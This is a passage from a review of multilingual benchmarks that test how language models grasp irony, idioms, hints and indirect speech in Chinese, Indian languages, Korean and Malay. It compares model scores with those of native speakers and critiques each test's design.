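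The Chinese results are harder to explain. All 15 models scored lower in Chinese than in English, including two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Chinese items may have lost the most in translation, or the Qwen models of early 2024 may have been better at English than at Chinese.

### How PILAPS is built

*PILAPS*, from November 2026, covers much newer models and includes some native speakers' scores. Its 1,886 items, half in English and half in Mandarin, come in three parts.

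The first part has 165 short scenes in each language, adapted from the English test PragMega. They cover deceit, humour, indirect speech, irony, metaphor, flouted maxims and coherence (whether two sentences fit together). In one scene, Lenny asks his date where she lives and she answers, "I live on the moon." The right answer is that she doesn't want him to know her address.

Another 718 items are short exchanges in which a model must decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no. For example, if someone is asked whether they are a morning person and says they are "more of a night owl", they mean no. GPT-4o alone adapted these items into Chinese, and annotators checked each one. Chinese has an equivalent of "night owl" that literally means "night cat", so the reply still implies no.

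The last 60 items come from television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese, and are split equally among humour, irony and flouted maxims. The English and Chinese items aren't translations of each other, so only the other two parts of the test are strictly matched.

The team tested eight models three times each, with slightly different instructions. The average gives equal weight to eleven tasks, three of which come from television comedies. The 60 television questions therefore make up 27% of a model's average, and the 718 brief exchanges make up 9%. Guessing would score about 28%.

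| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 93.5 | 92.9 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | 81.2 | 86.2 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 71.2 | 75.3 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 66.8 | 54.3 | −12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 59.0 | 62.3 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 58.4 | 59.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 53.0 | 41.9 | −11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 51.1 | 36.3 | −14.9 |

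The team switched off or minimised the built-in reasoning of the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models so that it wouldn't interfere with a separate experiment on prompts. These models might do better in normal use.

The matched items were all written in English first, yet the Chinese-made models did better on the Chinese versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also did better in Chinese on the brief exchanges. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 66% on the English originals and 77% on the translations. These results are the opposite of what a source-language advantage would produce, and they show that translation doesn't always make a question harder. GPT-4o may have made some hints more explicit as it translated them, much as the German translators of MultiPragEval did when they gave the uncle a vineyard.

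### Irony

The scenes include 25 items on irony. In one, John finishes a race far ahead of everyone, and a friend laughs and says, "You are so slow!" The television comedies supply 20 more irony items in each language. In an English one, a man with a stiff neck says he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing oil on him, meaning he would hate a massage.

| Model | Scenes, English | Scenes, Chinese | TV, English | TV, Chinese |
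|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.0 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.3 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 53.3 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7 | 42.7 | 35.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.3 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Average | 65.7 | 65.7 | 54.4 | 52.3 |

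On the matched scenes, the average is the same in both languages. The remark about the race probably translates well because the scene makes the irony clear. Anyone who knows that John won can see that "slow" is false, in any language. Irony that depends on a set phrase or a particle would be a harder test of Chinese.

The television scores are too erratic to support many conclusions about language. Qwen3 32B scored 35 points higher on the Chinese comedy than on the English one, while the smaller Qwen3 8B scored 13 points lower. Each question is worth five points, and the two comedies have different jokes.

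### Where a model comes from

*PILAPS* groups its models by the main language of the setting where they were developed. In English, the four English-origin models and the four Chinese-origin models have similar average scores (66.08% and 67.43%). In Chinese, the Chinese-origin models average 70.71%, about 14 points higher than the English-origin models' 56.34%.

On the eight matched tasks alone, the English-origin models fall from about 73% to 62%, and the Chinese-origin models rise from about 74% to 77%, so the use of different television comedies doesn't explain this difference.

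But three of the four English-origin models are Meta's Llama models, which fall by almost 13 points. The fourth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, drops only from 93.46% to 92.87%. The data would also fit a simpler claim, that Llama models from 2024 are weak in Chinese. The other group is hardly more varied, with three Qwen models and one from DeepSeek.

The team found that the pattern holds when any single model is left out, but this check can't separate origin from model family, because leaving out one Llama still leaves two. Their significance tests account for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of models. They acknowledge that origin and family overlap, and describe the result as an association.

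In an extra experiment in the same paper, the team tested four more small models, Tiny Aya Water, Ministral 3 3B, Gemma 4 E4B and SmolLM3 3B, all released in 2025 or 2026 by developers outside China. Each scored lower in Chinese than in English, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. The drop therefore isn't unique to Llama, but it averages about 4 points in these newer models, compared with 13 for Llama. They scored only 45% to 47% in English, so they had less room to fall.

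With the coherence task excluded, Gemini gave 6 wrong answers out of 375 on the English scenes and 17 on the Chinese ones. Its steady overall average hides this decline because it did better on the Chinese television comedy. Seventeen errors in three runs amount to about six questions, so a few awkward translations could account for the difference. The test is so easy for Gemini that it can't show whether the model is equally good at both languages or slightly worse at Chinese.

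The team suggests that the mix of languages in the training data may explain the pattern, but they didn't test this.

### Gemini and native speakers

Only the television questions have a human baseline, which the table compares with the models' scores.

| | Humour, English | Irony, English | Maxims, English | Humour, Chinese | Irony, Chinese | Maxims, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
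| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Average of all eight models | 41.7 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 42.3 | 52.3 | 49.0 |

Gemini beats the average native speaker in five of the six columns and is one point behind in the other. DeepSeek V4 Flash beats people on Chinese humour, ties with them on English irony and is behind in the other columns. The other six models score below people in every column, mostly by a wide margin. The paper's summary is correct that most models fall short of native speakers, but it gives little idea of how well the best one did.

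Gemini's lead is widest but least convincing on humour. In those questions, a model reads the start of an exchange from *The Big Bang Theory* and picks the line that completes the joke. The line from the broadcast script counts as correct. In one question, a friend tells a man to look on the bright side after a break-up. Asked what the bright side is, the friend says, "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." Transcripts of the show have been online for years. The team changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes but kept the wording of the dialogue, so a model could recall the punchline from its training data. People may have been marked wrong on some of these questions because they preferred another ending.

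Memory should help less with irony and maxims, because the team wrote those answer options itself. On these questions, Gemini leads people by five to ten points, or one or two questions out of 20, except on Chinese maxims. The team also told the ten participants per language, all from one university, to go with their first interpretation and not to revise earlier answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to read irony in these two comedies about as well as educated native speakers do. Showing that it reads irony better would take many more questions.

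### Literal errors

When the models were wrong, they most often took the remark at face value. On the irony scenes, they chose the literal distractor in 94% of their English errors and 85% of their Chinese ones. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have chosen the literal one about a third of the time.

People make literal errors as well, but less often as a share of their mistakes. The table compares them on the television questions.

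| | Models: literal share of errors | People: literal share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| English humour | 37.5% | 20.6% |
| English irony | 54.3% | 44.8% |
| English maxims | 65.2% | 59.5% |
| Chinese humour | 29.6% | 11.9% |
| Chinese irony | 75.6% | 15.0% |
| Chinese maxims | 35.9% | 16.7% |

The gap is in the same direction in every comparison. It is modest for English irony and maxims and much larger in Chinese, but the Chinese participants made so few errors that their percentages are unreliable. Their 15% on irony, for example, is three literal answers out of 20 errors.

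The figures for models also mostly describe weak models, which make most of the errors. Gemini gave only 18 wrong answers on the Chinese comedy, and about 17% of them were literal, against 47% for the eight models together. Eighteen errors are too few to establish much, but they give no sign that Gemini, the best model, shares the tendency toward literal answers in Chinese. In English, about 47% of its errors on the comedy were literal, close to the human range.

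The team then had the models write notes before answering. In one version, a model reasoned step by step, and in another it described what the speaker was thinking or intending. The model then saw the question again with its notes and chose an answer.

Step-by-step reasoning slightly increased the share of errors that were literal readings, in both languages and on both the scenes and the television comedies. It improved accuracy mainly on the brief yes-or-no exchanges, by 5.7 points in English and 3.4 in Chinese. Reasoning about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of literal errors from 79% to 73% on the English scenes and from 66% to 60% on the Chinese ones. It also raised accuracy on the television comedies by 3.3 points in English and 5.9 in Chinese.

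This second prompt may work partly by hinting at the answer. Its most successful wording asked what the speaker thinks or wants "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". The literal option is always wrong in a question about irony, so a model that simply avoided it and guessed among the rest would improve its odds from one in four to one in three. A test can detect this by including remarks that the speaker means literally, as MultiPragEval does in 60 of its 300 items. In everyday use, a model that always looked for hidden meanings would misread people who meant exactly what they said.

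The gains were also mostly in weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 54.3% to 60.8% in Chinese with the prompt about the speaker's mind. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell by one to two points in both languages.

### FLUID QA

FLUID QA (2025) tests whether models can use figurative language, rather than interpret it. It has 800 short dialogues in each of English, Korean and Chinese, with equal numbers of idioms, metaphors, similes and sarcastic remarks. Each dialogue has a blank, and the model chooses one of four expressions to fill it. GPT-4o translated sentences from an English collection and wrote the dialogues, and native speakers corrected the Korean and Chinese. *PILAPS* lists FLUID QA among the earlier tests with adapted items.

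The scores below run from 0 to 1, and guessing would earn about 0.25.

| Model | All items: English | Korean | Chinese | Sarcasm: English | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| ERNIE 4.0 Turbo (2024) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

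In FLUID QA, the three strongest models all did best in Chinese. The paper concludes that models are best in English and worst in Chinese, but that is true only of most of the weaker ones. Llama scored 0.20 in Chinese, which is below chance. Such a low score is often a sign of a technical problem, such as answers in a format the scoring program can't read.

Sarcasm was by far the hardest category. The creators say that every model scored below 0.25 on it, although their own figures for Claude and Gemini are between 0.39 and 0.50. Even those scores are poor, but the fill-in-the-blank format may partly explain them. One sentence in the source collection begins, "I love how my boss just took that project". If the blank replaces "love", then "hate" also makes a natural sentence, but a sincere one. The creators told GPT-4o to include an opposite or irrelevant word among the wrong options, so some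 questions may have had two defensible answers, and without a human baseline there is no way to know how many.

A smaller experiment with the same material is more useful because it measures how translation affects scores. Models classified single sentences as figurative or literal. With the adapted translations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.84 in English and 0.85 in Chinese, but its Chinese score was 0.73 with word-for-word translations of the same sentences. The switch to word-for-word translations also lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.73 to 0.60 in Chinese and from 0.70 to 0.56 in Korean. A study using only the word-for-word translations would have reported that Claude was 11 points worse in Chinese than in English, a gap that disappears with the adapted translations.

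### The newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) appear to have no published scores on any multilingual test of pragmatics. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash are the newest models with scores on a test that uses the same items in each language.

Other matched tests include some fairly recent models but measure different abilities. *M-GATE* (August 2026) includes Claude Opus 4.7 and covers grammar and translation. *BrainBench* (March 2026) asks commonsense questions in English and Chinese. Its models averaged 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese, but the difference varied by model. GPT-5.4 lost 8.3 points in Chinese when it used extended reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 6 points and reached 83.3%. Both models come from American companies, which is another reason not to predict a model's performance in Chinese from its country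 of origin.

Running the newest models on *PILAPS* would probably reveal little about how well they understand hints in Chinese. Gemini 3.5 Flash already scores about 95% on the Chinese scenes, and some of the remaining errors may be faults in the questions, so even a model that understood hints far better could score only slightly higher.

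## Tests written from scratch by native speakers

A matched test can only include hints that work in every language it covers. Native speakers writing a test from scratch can instead start from a farewell that only Tamil speakers use, or from a real Malay post, and ask models what it means.

A native test can't measure how much worse a model does in the test's language than in English. If a model answers 60% of a set of Punjabi questions correctly, its Punjabi may be weak, or the questions may be hard in any language. A human baseline would help distinguish these explanations, but not every native test has one.

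### How VakyArth works

VakyArth, which Singh and colleagues released in September 2026, covers five phenomena in 578 items: 185 in Hindi, 125 in Punjabi, 134 in Tamil and 134 in Malayalam. The writers drew on grammar references and their own knowledge, and the team removed items that a reader could answer from the surface wording alone. Most items are code-mixed with English, especially those in Hindi and Punjabi.

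| Phenomenon | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deixis | Words such as "here" or "tomorrow", whose reference depends on the situation | A Punjabi speaker says "come over here" to someone walking towards the wrong station gate |
| Speech acts | Requests, offers, warnings and refusals | A Punjabi father tells his son "100 times" not to play ball indoors |
| Implicature | Hints, idioms and exaggerations | A Hindi teacher tells a pupil he has "conquered a fort" by passing an exam |
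| Social pragmatics | Kinship, gender and politeness | A Malayalam speaker calls a friend's older sister "Anjana *chechi*", because "Anjana" alone would be disrespectful |
| Coherence | Which sentence best continues a passage | A Tamil paragraph lists the dishes of a banana-leaf meal in order |

Each phenomenon appears in three formats. In multiple choice, the model picks one of four interpretations. In natural language inference, it decides whether a passage supports a hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In the third, it translates the text into English.

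Singh and colleagues tested five models with openly available weights. They gave each model three worked examples before every question and limited its output to 128 tokens (words or word fragments), which left little room for reasoning. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five phenomena. Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice and 33% on inference.

| Model | Hindi choice | Punjabi choice | Tamil choice | Malayalam choice | All choice | All inference |
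|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 91 | 80 | 78 | 98 | 86 | 43 |
| Sarvam-105B (2026) | 95 | 69 | 65 | 80 | 77 | 43 |
| Command A 111B (2025) | 92 | 70 | 49 | 84 | 74 | 46 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 83 | 61 | 58 | 66 | 67 | 47 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 81 | 34 | 44 | 46 | 51 | 35 |

Gemma 4 did best on multiple choice, although it is much smaller than Sarvam and Command A. The team didn't test any of the leading commercial models, so VakyArth can't show how well the strongest systems of 2026 understand these languages.

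### Remarks that the models misread

In one Punjabi item, someone arrives late and their aunt announces that the VIP is here, so the programme can begin (*VIP aa gaye, hun program shuru kar dinde aa*). All five models took this as a warm welcome. A host could say the same words sincerely to a guest of honour. To understand that the aunt is complaining, the reader has to notice that the person is late and is only a relative.

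A Tamil item depends much more on its language. A mother tells departing guests *kai nenachittu ponganu*, "wet your hands and go". This is a traditional invitation to stay and eat, phrased so that the guests can easily decline. The options were that she was telling them to wash their hands, inviting them to eat there, telling them to go home and eat, or telling them to bathe before leaving. Sarvam and Command A chose washing. Llama, Gemma and Qwen chose going home to eat, so they may have connected wet hands with a meal but not with an invitation.

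Models also misinterpreted the soft refusal *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("Let's see, I'll try"), predicting that the speaker would come. In another example, a Punjabi parent says she will "bathe in the Ganga" once her daughter is married. The phrase expresses relief at having fulfilled a major duty, but every model predicted a trip to the river.

The remarks about wet hands and the Ganga could not appear in an English test, but the other two easily could, because English speakers also greet latecomers as VIPs and say "I'll try" when they mean no. The models might have failed those two items in English as well. Without English versions, nobody can tell whether the language or the irony caused the failures.

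Singh and colleagues' written summary of the errors is not always reliable. They say that all five models mistook a Punjabi aunt's "you look quite thin", a conventional expression of care, for mockery. But in their item-by-item results, only Llama accepted the hypothesis that she was mocking. The other four answered "neutral", which is also wrong according to the gold label but is a much smaller mistake.

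### A preference for the literal reading

When models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the literal distractor 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Singh and colleagues counted only questions where one distractor was clearly literal.

The comparison with chance probably overstates how unusual the models are. The writers designed the literal distractors to be tempting, so anyone who misses the hint is likely to pick them. In *PILAPS*, native speakers' mistakes on English irony were also literal more often than chance. VakyArth has no such figure for people.

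The inference questions show the same tendency. When the gold label was entailment, models got 78.8% right. When it was contradiction, they answered "entailment" 53.8% of the time and "contradiction" only 23.1% of the time. For example, three of the five models answered that the father who said "100 times" had given the same order 99 times before.

Because 57.5% of the inference items have contradiction as their gold label, a program that always answered "contradiction" would outscore every model in the table. A low score is therefore better evidence that a model tends to accept the hypothesis than that it is weak in Punjabi or Tamil. The line between contradiction and neutral is also debatable. Sarvam answered "neutral" for the father's exaggeration, which does not strictly rule out 99 earlier warnings. The answer "entailment" is much harder to defend, so the 53.8% is stronger evidence of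 literal reading than the accuracy scores are.

### How far to trust the scores

Besides the 204 translation items, there are 374 questions divided among two question formats, four languages and five phenomena, or about nine or ten for each combination. Some combinations have fewer. The Punjabi multiple-choice scores for coherence are all 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, which fits a set of only five questions. One question would then change a score by 20 points, so comparisons between phenomena within a language mean very little.

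Each language also had only one author, whose sense of what a phrase conveys became the gold label. No other native speakers took the test afterwards, so there is no human baseline. This matters most where the labels look doubtful. One Tamil paragraph gives the area, population and language of Tamil Nadu, and the next sentence labelled correct names the capital. Three models instead chose a sentence about tourism, Tamil literature or the film industry. Those would be less orderly continuations, but some native speakers might choose them too.

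Every model that Singh and colleagues compared item by item failed the same 24.7% of inference questions and the same 41.7% of social pragmatics questions. The researchers conclude that these items isolate a real weakness in pragmatic reasoning. That may be right, but every model would also fail questions with bad labels.

One native speaker per language rated four models' translations of a sample of 104 items on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings agreed fairly well (correlation 0.81) with scores from COMET, a program that compares a translation with a human reference. But COMET sometimes missed serious errors. In a Malayalam message, a speaker at the back gate of a station says not to come there, which Qwen3 translated as "Come here". COMET gave the translation 0.78, and the human rater gave it 1 out of 5.

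### Latin script and word fragments

VakyArth presents its Indian-language text in Latin letters to match everyday typing. When Singh and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice questions in each language's own script, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5%. The main results therefore understate how well these models answer the same questions in native script.

The effect varied a lot. Command A gained 17.8 points in Tamil, or about eight questions, and nothing in Hindi. Qwen3 gained 23 points in Malayalam but did slightly worse in Punjabi. With so few questions, much of this variation could be noise.

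Evidence from health messaging suggests that the overall effect is real. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) had models sort messages by urgency, using ones that mothers and caregivers had sent to a health service. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. To hold the content constant, the team also had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions into both scripts. Models scored 5.4 points lower on average in Latin letters, close to the 5.9-point gap in VakyArth.

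Sorting messages by urgency requires little understanding of irony or indirectness, so a model may lose points on a hint in Latin script simply because the text is harder to read. Converting the real messages back to native script raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-Next 80B's (2025) from 70.5 to 78.0. The same conversion might recover some of the points lost on VakyArth.

By contrast, *RomanLens* (2025) found that models represent a concept in similar ways internally whether the input is in native or Latin script. Both results could be true if models recognise individual words in Latin letters but have more trouble with whole informal sentences, where spelling varies. Most tests can't settle this because they leave out Latin-script text. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) lists three widely used collections, XQuAD, IndicQA and MLQA, that have none.

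The way words are split into tokens may also cause difficulty. The tokeniser, the program that splits them, breaks a word into more pieces if the word was rare in the data used to build the program. These are the average tokens per word for VakyArth's Latin-script text.

| Tokeniser | Hindi | Punjabi | Tamil | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.76 | 1.73 | 2.84 | 3.82 |
| Qwen | 1.96 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 4.32 |
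| Llama | 1.95 | 1.90 | 3.15 | 4.44 |

For comparison, *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports about 1.2 tokens per English word for recent tokenisers from the same three families, measured on a different text. But Tamil and Malayalam build long words from many meaningful parts, so one word often expresses what takes several words in English. Their higher counts don't necessarily mean that the tokeniser splits the text in bad places.

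VakyArth gives little sign that the number of tokens per word determines comprehension. Gemma 4 had its best multiple-choice score in Malayalam, the language with the most tokens per word, while Llama had its worst in Punjabi, the language with the fewest. This is weak evidence because the questions differ between languages. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy with tokens per word across 16 languages and found that the relationship depends on the model. In elementary mathematics, tokens per word accounted for 52% of the variation in accuracy for Aya 23 35B (2024) but only 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024).

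Developers can reduce how much a tokeniser splits words. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an extended tokeniser that cut Malayalam from 4.97 to 2.77 tokens per word and Tamil from 3.77 to 2.29. This reduces the computation needed to process text, but a model still needs data from which to learn the conventions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared models' internal representations of their assistant role across languages. A language's share of web text still predicted the results after the researchers controlled for token splitting.

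### Idioms in 18 languages

Models lean towards the literal meaning in VakyArth, but strong models lean towards the figurative one in MIDI, an idiom test by Almheiri and colleagues. MIDI has 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, none of them English. For about 80% of the idioms, it includes both figurative and literal uses. An English equivalent would be one passage that uses "kick the bucket" to mean dying and another that uses it to mean kicking a pail.

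The model reads a sentence or short dialogue and picks the meaning of the phrase from four options. Two are meanings the phrase can have in some context, and two are distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 75.5% overall and GPT-5.2 (2025) scored 74.4%, but scores differed greatly between the two uses. In the table, "high" means Chinese, Japanese and Russian, "medium" means Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic, and "low" means the 12 languages and dialects with the fewest digital resources.

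| Model | Figurative, high | Figurative, medium | Figurative, low | Literal, high | Literal, medium | Literal, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 40.2 | 72.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 86.7 | 35.2 | 76.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 96.9 | 96.2 | 76.4 | 43.8 | 71.7 | 53.3 |

Gemini recognized nearly all the idioms, even in the low group, which includes Yoruba, Minangkabau and Tamil, but it often gave the idiomatic meaning when the context called for the literal one. When shown each phrase without context, it preferred the figurative meaning by 79 percentage points. Mixtral 8x7B (2023), which had almost no preference, did best on literal uses despite being much weaker overall.

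The wording of the question, "What does the phrase mean?", may encourage this error, since someone who recognises an idiom could reasonably give its dictionary meaning. Some literal options also fit the dialogue better than the sentence, especially in Japanese. But the wording can't explain the whole gap between models and people, because native speakers who took a tenth of the test in nine languages averaged 94%, while the best commercial model in each language averaged 81%.

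The mixture of uses also distorts comparisons between languages. GPT-5.2 did equally well on figurative uses in the medium and high groups. With literal uses included, it scored 90% on sentences in the medium group, which includes Indonesian and Vietnamese, and 65% in the high group, which includes Russian. The medium group has fewer literal uses, which are the harder questions, because only 57% of the Indonesian idioms in MIDI have them and none of the Vietnamese idioms do.

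Among the nine languages with a human baseline, the gap between commercial and open models was widest in Yoruba. People scored 96%, the best commercial model 89% and the best open model 23%, about the same as guessing. In Russian, the best open model scored higher than the best commercial one, 86% to 65%, but people scored 99%.

### Chinese dialogue and online comments

*Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced SwordsmanImp, a set of 200 dialogues from the sitcom *My Own Swordsman*. The dialogues average nearly seven turns, and each comes with four possible interpretations of one line. *PILAPS* later used the same sitcom.

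In one scene, Wei complains that she finally slipped away from home, only to hear more nagging. When Xiaoguo seizes on "slipped away", Wei claims she meant skating, because the capital is covered in ice. The Chinese words for slipping away and skating share the syllable *liū*, so a translator would have to invent a new excuse for her. The right answer is that Wei has let out a secret and is trying to cover it up.

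GPT-4, tested in November 2023, answered 94.0% of the questions correctly. Ten Chinese undergraduates averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32 questions. The next best model, CausalLM 14B (2023), reached 78.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) reached 55.0%. So by late 2023, one model had nearly solved a test that native speakers wrote with culturally specific material.

However, Yue and colleagues had removed remarks that depended on slang, regional speech or internet jokes, and added background about the characters where readers needed it. These changes made the questions fair to people who hadn't seen the show, but they also excluded the kind of convention a model is least likely to have learned.

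They then had 15 linguistics students rate models' explanations of 32 dialogues. GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.24 for reasonableness, apparently out of 5. CausalLM's averaged 2.33, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 3.17, although CausalLM had done far better at picking an answer. Some models can evidently recognise the right interpretation in a list without being able to produce it.

SwordsmanImp also shows why comparing a native test with an unrelated English one can mislead. An older model, text-davinci-002 (2022), scored over 60% on an English test of pragmatics but 24% on SwordsmanImp. Yue and colleagues attribute this to their longer and more complicated dialogues, not to Chinese. Difficulty probably played a part, but the design doesn't separate its effect from that of language.

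A newer Chinese test suggests that the question is still open despite GPT-4's success. For *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected indirect and playful comments from four Chinese platforms, keeping only those that depend on context and that a reader could plausibly misunderstand. Eight models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, drafted questions about the comments. Native speakers rejected about a quarter of the questions and corrected others, leaving 4,735 with five options each.

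The eight models averaged 68.7% on questions they had not drafted, and the best reached 81.4%. Two people who each answered a sample of 300 questions averaged 90.8%. Models often noticed that a comment was ironic or playful but got its target or the speaker's attitude wrong. These errors would not have shown up if the test had only asked whether the comment was sarcastic.

Surprisingly, the best model score came from Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that does not usually beat GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. This may reflect a quirk of the questions and is a reason to wait for a repeat of the test before drawing conclusions about individual models. The human lead is more secure, since humans outscored all eight models.

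### Korean statements that work as requests

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, put the same sentence into two situations. In one, a wife getting ready to go out asks about the weather, and her husband informs her, "It's nice outside." In the other, a wife sees her husband lying on the sofa all day and says the same thing, meaning that they should go out. The test has 120 such pairs (240 items), and the indirect uses are requests or suggestions, promises, and expressions of feeling.

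Like the literal remarks in MultiPragEval, the direct half catches models that always look for a hidden meaning.

| | Direct | Indirect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 69.2 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 84.7 | 58.1 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 83.6 | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Solar 10.7B (2023) | 84.4 | 45.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 63.6 | 36.7 | 50.1 |

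Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same overall score but made very different errors. GPT-4 Turbo did much worse on indirect uses than on direct ones, as did the other ten models in the study. Claude 3 Opus was the only model that did better on indirect uses, as the 52 Korean participants did. All these models are long out of date, but the method would still work on current ones.

The human score of 77.6% is low for native speakers. They had to choose among technical labels such as "claiming" and "providing information". They confused the direct and indirect labels less often than any model did, so much of their difficulty probably came from telling the other labels apart.

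The gold label for at least one item seems to be wrong. A restaurant employee tells people waiting in line, "It's sold out." The expected answer is that the employee is suggesting they go elsewhere, but all 52 participants and all 12 models chose "providing information". Koo and colleagues present this as evidence that factual statements are hard to recognise as suggestions. But if no native speaker takes the remark as a suggestion, a model that chooses "providing information" matches how Koreans understand it. This problem would be hard to notice without a human baseline. In a clearer case, where the speaker points at an air conditioner and says "It's too cold", 51 of the participants and ten of the models recognised a request.

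Every group did best on expressions of feeling, many of which are set phrases. Koreans, for example, call delicious food "honey-flavoured" and bad food "dog food". When these expressions were used indirectly, people scored 90.8% and Claude 3 Opus scored 87.5%. People scored 72.5% on requests and suggestions, and Claude 3 Opus scored 63.3%.

### Two Malay particles

Discourse particles are harder to define in a dictionary than set phrases. In *Can Large Language Models Handle Discourse Particles?*, Yusoff, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied two from colloquial Malay. *Kan* usually appeals to shared knowledge or agreement, as in *Dia dah makan, kan?* ("He already ate, right?"). *Ke* marks a question or doubt, as in *Awak marah ke?* ("Are you mad?"), but can also turn a sentence into a challenge.

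Three native-speaking linguists independently labelled the 187 utterances in the MalayPrag test, most of which came from Reddit and Twitter. The ten models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from 2026, and GPT-5, from 2025. One task was to assign each utterance one of seven functions, such as a real request for confirmation or a hostile rhetorical question. The models averaged 28.0% on this task, compared with 14.3% for random guessing, and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 35.3%.

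Accuracy rose to 52.5% when the prompt included the linguists' labels for five features, such as the speaker's certainty and emotion. Step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 32.4%. Yusoff and colleagues conclude that the features help models connect a particle with its function. However, they had created the seven functions by grouping utterances with similar features, so the labels inevitably gave away much of the answer.

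Another task was to fill a gap with *kan*, *ke* or nothing. Models averaged 43.0%, against 33.3% for guessing, but the sentence alone may not determine the answer. The Malay for "He already ate" works with either particle or with none, depending on what the speaker knows. The team made some items by deleting *kan* or replacing it with *ke*, and native speakers confirmed that the results sounded natural. Neither task has a human baseline, so it is unclear what score would be good.

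Yusoff and colleagues suggest that models handle English particles much better. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) gives reason to doubt this, because it found that models separated the basic senses of English "just" but struggled with the finer ones. One comparison in MalayPrag varied the language of the instructions. Models labelling the five features averaged 69.3% with English instructions and 65.2% with Malay ones. The utterances were in Malay both times, so this small difference reflects how models handle technical instructions in each language, not how well they understand Malay particles.

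### Where the tests agree

The strongest models in these studies are good at understanding the meanings attached to well-known phrases, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's figurative scores in MIDI and Claude 3 Opus's results on Korean expressions of feeling show. The open models failed with "wet your hands" and the Ganga, but they were weaker models, and those phrases may be rare in writing.

Models do worse when the same words allow two readings and only the situation shows which is meant. Most models chose the literal reading too often in the Korean pairs, while the best models chose the figurative one too often in MIDI. Both biases may arise because a model chooses the reading it has seen most often for those words, which is a weather report for "it's nice outside" and the figurative sense for a famous idiom. A test whose correct answers are nearly all non-literal, such as SwordsmanImp, can detect only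 the bias toward literal readings.

People outscored the best model on three of the four tests with a human baseline, by 13 points in MIDI, 9 on the Chinese comments and 6 on the Korean statements. On SwordsmanImp, GPT-4 scored one point higher than people. These figures don't measure how much of the gap is due to the language, because no study used the same procedure with English speakers or English questions. Koo and colleagues plan to build versions in languages such as English, Chinese and German, which would allow that comparison if the situations still work when translated.

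## Sarcasm and irony in real posts

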